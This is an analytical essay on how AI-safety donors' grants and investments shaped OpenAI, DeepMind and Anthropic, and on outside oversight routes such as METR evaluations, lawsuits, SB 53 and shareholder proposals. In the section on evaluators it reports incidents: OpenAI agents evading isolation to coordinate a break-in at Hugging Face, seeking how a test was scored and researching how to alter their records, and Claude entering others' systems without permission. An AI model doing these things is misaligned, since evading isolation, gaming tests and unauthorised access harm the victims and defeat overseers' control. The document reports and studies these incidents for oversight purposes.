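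That was a blunt remark for an early investor to make on such a day, and it counts against the idea that money or friendship kept him silent. But Moskovitz had given up his shares nearly two years earlier, and he criticized the whole industry without naming any decision by Anthropic that he thought was wrong. Listeners can't tell whether he chose not to name one or whether his time as a board observer obliged him not to.

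The wider field has been much harsher. Nolan reports that some prominent safety figures openly broke with Anthropic before its listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. So early investments by safety donors have not silenced the field, though most of the charitable money from Anthropic's listing has not arrived yet.

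Subtler effects are harder to rule out. A newcomer to the field wrote that they had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy had made it harder to campaign for AI safety laws because it feared the effect on Anthropic. This account is secondhand and names nobody, so it deserves little weight. Coefficient is better placed than any critic to provide evidence. It could publish how often it funds groups that want binding limits on Anthropic, how often it turns them down, and which of its staff stayed out of each decision.

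## What did the labs gain from these relationships?

Critics have accused funders who feared AI of helping the labs in two ways. The funders' money may have sped up the technology they were worried about, and their reputations may have given the labs legitimacy with recruits, regulators and the public.

### Would OpenAI have found the money anyway?

The longest argument is about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff use it to show why donors in this field struggle to agree even about decisions they made years ago. A donor worried about AI has to compare the real world with an imagined one in which the grant never happened, whereas environmental groups can measure carbon emissions or water quality.

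After reviewing messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would never have got going without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it would most likely have looked for investors sooner, or that its first donors would have given more. The grant's critics imagine that without it OpenAI would have been weaker and AI progress slower, but Moskovitz hoped the grant had slowed AI down slightly.

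The first part is hard to dispute, since OpenAI had launched more than a year before the grant. The claim that other donors would have stepped in looks weaker now than when Moskovitz wrote. He pointed out that the original donors had promised up to $1 billion, which OpenAI could in theory have drawn on. But as Musk's lawsuit revealed, OpenAI received only about $133 million through 2020, and Musk's payments stopped in the same year that Open Philanthropy's began. The $133 million presumably includes the grant, in which case Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of it.

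Musk's departure is also the closest thing to a test of whether OpenAI could replace a big donor. OpenAI coped fairly well, getting new donors and more money from Hoffman within months. This suggests it could have replaced some of Open Philanthropy's money, though perhaps not all, and not from Musk.

OpenAI's accounts could settle part of the argument by showing how many months of spending the grant covered, though not who else would have provided the money.

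### Does extra money buy extra luck?

Another critic accepted that OpenAI would have existed without the grant but doubted that it would have done as well, because research of this kind depends partly on luck. If an expensive experiment disappoints, the researchers' remaining cash may determine whether they drop the approach or adjust it and try again.

The critic compared this to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance of a winning ball each time. A winning ball stands for a model so impressive that large investors want to pay for the next one. A lab with $100 million, about what OpenAI would have received in donations without the grant, can make 100 draws. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the lab has about a 63% chance of at least one winner. Another $30 million buys 30 more draws and raises that chance to about 73%.

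Ten percentage points is a lot if you think OpenAI's success made the world more dangerous, but the calculation assumes that nobody else would have given the money. If other donors would have given $15 million, the lab would have had a 69% chance without the grant, and the grant added only about four points. If they would have given the whole $30 million, the grant added nothing. The critic similarly accepted that a lab gains very little from a grant of that size if it can already draw on far more money.

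Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy. He had watched many funding rounds as a director of Vicarious, and raising money there had taken somebody who was excited by the story, plus some smaller milestones along the way. He also thought the critic had overestimated how impressive a model OpenAI would have needed. Without the grant, OpenAI would have had to replace $30 million on whatever terms it could get, which takes a much less impressive model than raising $1 billion.

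By the same arithmetic, if a modest result would have been enough and each draw had a 5% chance of producing one, the lab with $100 million would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. The extra $30 million would have added less than half a percentage point. So the two men's disagreement about luck is largely a disagreement about how good a result OpenAI needed to show.

Microsoft's decision to invest in 2019 is some evidence on this. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that Bill Gates was the last holdout among those considering the deal, and that OpenAI's researchers won him over just enough by demonstrating an improved version of GPT-2 that April. This supports the critic for a sum as large as $1 billion, but it doesn't show that a smaller investor would have been as demanding.

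It also complicates Moskovitz's hope that the grant slowed things down. Without the grant, OpenAI might have run short of cash and gone to investors in 2018. If they would have invested, the grant delayed the money for hundreds of extra draws. But OpenAI had no GPT-2 to show them in 2018. If they would have refused, the grant helped keep OpenAI going until it had something better to show. Nobody can measure which would have happened, so nobody can tell whether the grant slowed OpenAI down or sped it up.

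### The money for DeepMind and Anthropic

Thiel's early investment in DeepMind may have been the hardest money to replace, because so few other investors were interested. Campos and Schiff note that he was also the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel may have been the most valuable thing that people worried about AI gave to any lab.

Tallinn says Anthropic could have raised as much without him, and thinks it might even have got a better price. He argues that prominent AI researchers have no trouble finding investors, and that venture capitalists funded several other companies started by people who had left OpenAI. He has an interest in believing this, since it means his investment did little to speed up AI, but his argument is still quite convincing for a round of $124 million.

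That argument is less convincing for the roughly $500 million that FTX invested the following year, months before ChatGPT's release. The investment was about four times the size of the whole first round. Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not invest huge sums in scaling up AI models until after ChatGPT. If she is right, Anthropic might have struggled to find another backer willing to pay that much in early 2022.

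Without FTX's money, Anthropic probably wouldn't have struggled for long, because Google had invested $300 million by the following spring. FTX's money may therefore have brought forward some of Anthropic's work by about a year, a real effect but much smaller than creating a lab that would not otherwise have existed. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, and the early investments matter now only because they may have helped it reach that point sooner.

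### Was OpenAI buying an endorsement?

Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy gave up part of its reputation, as well as $30 million, for its seat on OpenAI's board. The money was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI's donors had pledged, so some people in 2017 thought Open Philanthropy had got the seat cheaply. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support.

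As Hoffman pointed out, OpenAI could have had Karnofsky's advice by inviting him over to talk. But the donation and board seat also showed everyone else that the main funder of AI safety work now backed OpenAI.

A commenter on Hoffman's blog replied that OpenAI hardly needed the help, since it had famous founders, full funding and all the recruits it wanted. The commenter also couldn't think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman answered that he was worried about newcomers who would arrive a year later. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought newcomers who saw this, and heard no criticism of OpenAI from the other groups Open Philanthropy funded, would assume that the experts agreed about OpenAI.

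He had a little evidence that people read the grant sizes as a ranking. He remembered several users of Hacker News, a technology forum, calling the grant to OpenAI a slap in the face to Yudkowsky's institute, which had received about a sixtieth as much. But he could no longer link to the comments, and anger from a few users doesn't show that OpenAI gained any standing with the public.

Another commenter raised what turned out to be the best objection, that a $1 billion pledge didn't mean OpenAI had $1 billion. The grant was closer to a quarter of the donations OpenAI actually received than to the 3% implied by the pledge. OpenAI therefore had an ordinary reason to want the money, and we don't need to assume the grant secretly bought something to explain the deal.

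Hoffman had an answer to this too. If the money was significant, then Open Philanthropy had substantially enlarged an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous. The figures from the lawsuit therefore weaken his argument about endorsement but strengthen the complaint that the grant sped OpenAI up. (OpenAI may of course have wanted both the cash and the publicity.)

Moskovitz pointed out that start-ups routinely give board seats to their major early backers, which would explain this seat without any hidden motive. The comparison is loose, though, because investors get seats partly to protect their shares, and Open Philanthropy had none. One of Hoffman's commenters suggested instead that OpenAI wanted Karnofsky's views and would have given him a seat for nothing, but found that charging for it made it easier to turn other organisations away. Hoffman thought most of this was probably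 true and saw no conflict with his own account.

In its write-up, Open Philanthropy explained only its own reasons for making the grant. It said the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", and that it hoped to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Emails among OpenAI's founders from early 2017 might show what they hoped to get in return. Without those emails, Hoffman's claim about the founders' motives remains a guess, though researchers can look for the effects he predicted.

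### Did the investors' names attract recruits?

Tallinn has conceded part of the case about legitimacy, writing that it was plausible, though unclear to him, that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped Anthropic with its initial recruiting. If venture capitalists would have paid more for the same shares, as his remark about price suggests, the founders gave up money by choosing him and presumably got something in return. They may have wanted help with recruiting, or investors who would not press them for profits.

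Both labs named these backers in public announcements, but most companies do that, and a press release has many readers besides recruits. A job advertisement or recruiter's email that mentioned the investors' concern about safety would be much better evidence that the labs used these relationships to recruit, but there seems to be no public example of one.

Anthropic's founders may not have needed the help. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away a share of one's income, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early, was the 67th. Many other early employees came from the effective altruism movement. People in those circles could judge the founders for themselves and would have learned little more from the names of the shareholders. One employee who joined in 2021 has said he saw Anthropic as an extraordinarily good way to help AI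 go well for humanity, without mentioning who had funded it.

This claim would be the easiest of the claims about legitimacy to test. Somebody could ask Anthropic's first hundred employees, and the people who turned down its offers, whether the investors had affected their decision, though their memories might be unreliable after five years. Anthropic could also check whether candidates accepted its offers more often after the announcement in May 2021, but candidates also learned from that announcement that the company could now afford to pay them.

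### Standing with experts and governments

In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the community these funders and recruits belong to, based on its online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, and a relatively small group with a great deal of influence over policy. A major funder's approval should influence opinion more in such a community than in one where strangers routinely check each other's claims. This makes Hoffman's worry more believable, but it doesn't show how much one grant raised the community's opinion of OpenAI.

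Campos and Schiff compare friendships between AI developers and people trying to prevent harm from AI to friendships between oil executives and environmental activists. They think these ties helped the two sides form unusual alliances. Their main example is a one-sentence statement from 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It made news around the world, largely because the heads of the leading AI companies signed it.

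Both sides gained from this. Campaigners got attention for a danger that many people had dismissed, and the executives appeared beside hundreds of professors as people who took it seriously. It is much less clear that funding had anything to do with it, since Altman and Amodei had talked about the risks for years and might have signed anyway. Campos has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety policy, so he isn't a neutral observer of these alliances.

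Paul Christiano is a more direct example of someone with a formal tie supporting a lab's position. In autumn 2023, about a month after he became an Anthropic trustee, he encouraged people worried about AI to support responsible scaling policies like the one Anthropic had just adopted. A critic of Anthropic says the company was promoting the same idea to the American and British governments at the time. Britain then asked the leading labs to set out such policies before its AI Safety Summit that November.

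Christiano's support probably helped Anthropic, because many people in the field respected him. But he also wrote that the policies were no substitute for regulation and that the public should demand more safety than voluntary promises would provide. His reputation came from his research, not from the Trust, so he might have written the same thing without the seat. No minister or official seems to have said publicly whether his view, or anybody's money, affected their own views.

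### When the donors became a liability

Anthropic's links to these donors have done it more harm than good with the Trump administration. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). He meant that it was frightening people into passing laws that would hurt its smaller competitors. Sacks was attacking Anthropic's policies, but others soon criticized its supporters too. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, argued that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence (Fortune, 2025). By November Sacks was complaining about "propaganda money", most of which Fortune (2025) traced to the effective altruism community.

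Opponents also pointed to the donors' party politics. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* listed Moskovitz's $38 million gift to a group supporting Kamala Harris in 2024 and Bankman-Fried's donation to Joe Biden's campaign in 2020. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, accused Moskovitz and other rich donors of using the language of "safety" to disguise what they wanted. Moskovitz's donations to Democrats are on record, but the claim about disguise is the group's own, and he has been open about wanting to reduce the risks from AI.

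In September 2026 a memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network, and noted that Daniela's husband, Karnofsky, had once led a philanthropy concerned with AI safety. The adviser called these ties "The Anthropic knot".

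Anthropic has tried to put some distance between itself and effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Askell said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reports that after Sacks's first attack, Dario Amodei published a post about how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, citing its government contracts and its support for Trump's AI plan. Mowshowitz thinks that in its filing for the stock market listing, Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible and mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly. Anthropic would have less reason to do this if it still gained much from its early backers' reputation.

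It is hard to say how much of the hostility the donors caused, but Anthropic would probably have faced most of it even if venture capitalists had provided all its funding. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in the same filing, Anthropic warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" and gave its position on AI safety as the reason. Curi and Caputo also report that the White House thinks Anthropic employs too many Democrats. One senior official told them that colleagues had advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird".

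OpenAI also took Open Philanthropy's money, and in September 2026 Altman also called for AI development to slow down. Yet Trump's allies chose Amodei as their main target. This suggests that an old grant does a lab little harm by itself, and that Anthropic's family ties and its disputes with the administration matter more.

The consequences are easier to count than the causes because a lost contract or a refused approval has a date and often a price. The Washington Examiner published its list of donations because the government had just approved Anthropic to supply AI to federal agencies, so at that point the donors had not prevented the company from winning approval. The September memo also did not deter the investors who bought Anthropic's shares when the company listed two months later.

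## Do evaluators, courts and laws show outsiders more?

A donor doesn't have to fund a frontier lab to learn what happens inside it. In August 2026 three researchers published an account of a serious incident at OpenAI after studying more than a thousand private records of its AI agents at work. They were external evaluators, meaning outsiders who test a lab's models or review its safety claims under an access agreement. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, and the third came from Redwood Research on contract.

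Lawsuits, disclosure laws and shares in listed companies can also reveal information that a lab would rather keep private. The same questions matter for each of these as for a grant or a board seat: what the outsider sees, whether they may publish it, who can end their access, who pays and whether the lab changes what it does.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI at first planned for the researchers investigating the incident to spend two days at its offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Directors and investors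 would rarely see such detailed records.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to dates it chose, and the researchers could not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. They could therefore report what the agents had done in those weeks, but not whether OpenAI had responded well.

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the public report. OpenAI cut some figures and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

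Those conclusions were embarrassing. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main goal seemed to be learning how OpenAI's test was scored.

METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It still had a reason to be gentle. The researchers wrote that they knew a report like theirs might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. A donor who wants to stay in contact with a lab is under similar pressure, but few donors have admitted it so plainly.

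OpenAI gave METR more data when asked and used METR's work in its own report. The investigation had no mandate to review OpenAI's safety practices, and METR's account gives no sign that it changed them.

### The dismissals

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). A week later the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled anything sensitive.

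OpenAI replied that an investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He answered that "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI had given him no further details, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

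Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it something they shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against staff it finds inconvenient. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing the rule and describing in general terms what each person shared.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make an evaluator's work harder. METR depended on OpenAI's employees to answer questions and collect data during a busy period. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. If employees start checking every answer with a lawyer, an evaluator could learn much less under the same contract.

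### Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic more often. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. The reviewers based their work only on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, which Anthropic showed them. Anthropic could have altered the review or stopped its publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

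Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

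Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, promised much closer access. Six METR researchers would get company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, and Anthropic would encourage employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes. It can still demand redactions in set categories, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

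The first big test came on 5 November, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) gives the main finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Dario Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic's shares were due to start trading two weeks later. A director or investor who knew how much development had sped up could not properly have made it public.

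According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. For this assessment Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader right than the one it had announced in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and how much its own findings relied on the redacted evidence. It added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but have to trust how it interpreted the evidence they can't see.

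On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold when Anthropic wrote the report. This disagreement is specific and public, unlike a private doubt in a boardroom, so Anthropic can answer it in its next report.

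### What the reviews have changed

Anthropic has revised documents in response to METR. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and expected the public version to follow the later one. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to update it too. Better reports are useful, but they don't necessarily reduce the risks they describe.

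Anthropic itself provides a stronger example. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, it noticed a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Without METR's review, the fourth incident might have taken much longer to find.

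Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists other changes the company made in August, when it was still only planning the METR review, so they can't be credited to METR.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to give up the audit.

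The comparison with banks is weak for the same reason. The law requires banks to admit examiners, while Anthropic has only promised access publicly and would risk its reputation, rather than break a law, by withdrawing it.

METR has repeatedly told Anthropic that the company's arguments were inadequate, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. METR also doesn't rely on a single lab, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). No donor or director in the earlier cases could compare four companies in this way.

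Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, raises a different worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators of AI risk therefore have to use judgement, whereas auditors can check a company's accounts against accepted standards. For this reason, she wants labs to publish the evidence so that other people can debate it. The redactions in November show that Anthropic is far from doing so.

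### Courts and attorneys general

A court can compel people to answer. Musk's lawsuit revealed Brockman's private notes, Sutskever's account of the attempt to remove Altman, and sworn evidence about a disputed safety review. OpenAI would probably not have volunteered any of this, and once lawyers had presented it in open court, anyone could repeat it.

But most of the evidence was several years old, and the lawyers chose it to support claims about money and promises. They brought up dangerous models only where it helped their side. A judge can seal documents, and a settlement before the trial would have kept much of the material private. Most donors also couldn't afford such a lawsuit. Musk could, and he had a competing AI company's interests to consider.

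Lawsuits can also let a lab seek information about its critics. In 2025 OpenAI used its legal case with Elon Musk to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised it, asking about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, saw the subpoenas as intimidation.

The judge dismissed Musk's claims, so the trial did not require OpenAI to change anything. The attorneys general of California and Delaware achieved more without a trial. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and said it had done so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general, an acknowledgment of outside influence that labs have rarely made so directly.

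Under the final agreements, officials from the two states can also meet OpenAI's senior staff four times a year and the nonprofit's board twice a year, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight. OpenAI cannot end these meetings on its own, but the public doesn't attend them, and a future attorney general may care less about AI. Taxpayers pay for this work, although campaigners, many of them funded by donations, helped persuade the officials to act.

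### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state some of the information that worried donors wanted. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

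Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's agents had researched ways to alter their own records, but it is debatable whether that is enough to meet this clause.

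The public sees the frameworks and model reports, though companies may redact them to protect trade secrets or security. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries about internal use from public records requests, so the public does not see those. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

The large labs have published their frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its main safety policy and contains nothing binding about internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Still, publishing a framework lets outsiders hold a lab to its stated commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording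 was ambiguous and that the model had not needed the safeguards.

SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. METR is none of these, so the law would not obviously protect an employee who told METR more than they were allowed to.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models on the European market to keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign, companies send the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each of these models. The European Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026. Most of what companies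 file stays confidential, so European officials may now know more about some models than an early investor in the same lab does.

Legislators can take these rights away. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic drafted a federal bill, leaked in October 2026, that would have overridden much state law.

### Shares in listed companies

Anyone can buy shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. Under US rules, a shareholder who has held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years can ask for a vote on a proposal at its annual meeting. These votes rarely bind the company, and the shareholder sees nothing that the public doesn't.

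In December 2023, about 21% of shareholder votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on AI and misinformation. Similar proposals in 2024 got about 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta, where the founders control most of the votes. At Amazon, about 10% supported a board committee on AI. A proposal about how Microsoft obtains its training data got about 36% in December 2024.

Microsoft promised its first annual report on responsible AI in July 2023 and published it in May 2024. The misinformation vote came five months before publication but after the promise, so it probably didn't cause the report. None of these proposals covered unreleased models or safety incidents, which the funders of AI labs most wanted to know about.

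Anthropic is now a listed company. Its prospectus, published in October 2026, disclosed its finances and the founders' voting power, and the company must now publish regular accounts and report major events. But these rules are meant to protect investors, so a danger to the public may not require disclosure until it threatens the share price. The founders also hold a majority of the votes, so no shareholder proposal can pass without their support.

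OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a prospectus yet. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reorganised that team's work as part of streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. The public learned of the change from the press, and it isn't clear that a listed company would have had to announce it.

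### Funding an evaluator instead of a lab

The table sets these routes beside funding a lab.

| Route | Non-public material seen | Can the outsider publish it? | Who can end the access? | Who pays? | Known changes at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or small stake | Little, without a board seat or contract | Usually not | The lab, or a buyer of the company | Donor or investor | Hard to establish |
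| External evaluator | Transcripts, internal reports, staff's knowledge | Conclusions, with redactions | The lab | Donors, with free model access from labs | Revised reports and a wider search for incidents |
| Lawsuit | Old messages and sworn testimony | Yes, once in open court | The judge, or the parties by settling | The parties | None ordered in Musk's case |
| Attorneys general | Restructuring plans, regular briefings | Mostly not | The states | Taxpayers | OpenAI's nonprofit kept control |
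| Disclosure laws | Incident and risk reports, seen by officials | Only the public documents | Legislators | Taxpayers and the labs | Published frameworks |
| Listed shares | None | Does not apply | Does not apply | Shareholder | Little |

Evaluators are the easiest route for donors to fund. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so it needs philanthropy. METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. At that price, the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI would have paid for two of those lines of work for three years.

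In 2017 donors did not have that choice, because METR had not been founded and OpenAI had no programme for outside evaluators. A donor who chooses an evaluator today also gives up the kind of vote that Karnofsky had on OpenAI's decisions. METR can only publish its opinion and hope that the lab, its customers or a government will act on it, and it would not be free to share the confidential material it sees with its donors.

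An evaluator that relied on gifts from Anthropic's newly rich employees would have the same conflict of interest as any other group they fund. Steady funding from donors without such ties would avoid that conflict. It would also let METR keep working if a lab denied it access, since METR has tested released models from DeepSeek and others without help from their developers.
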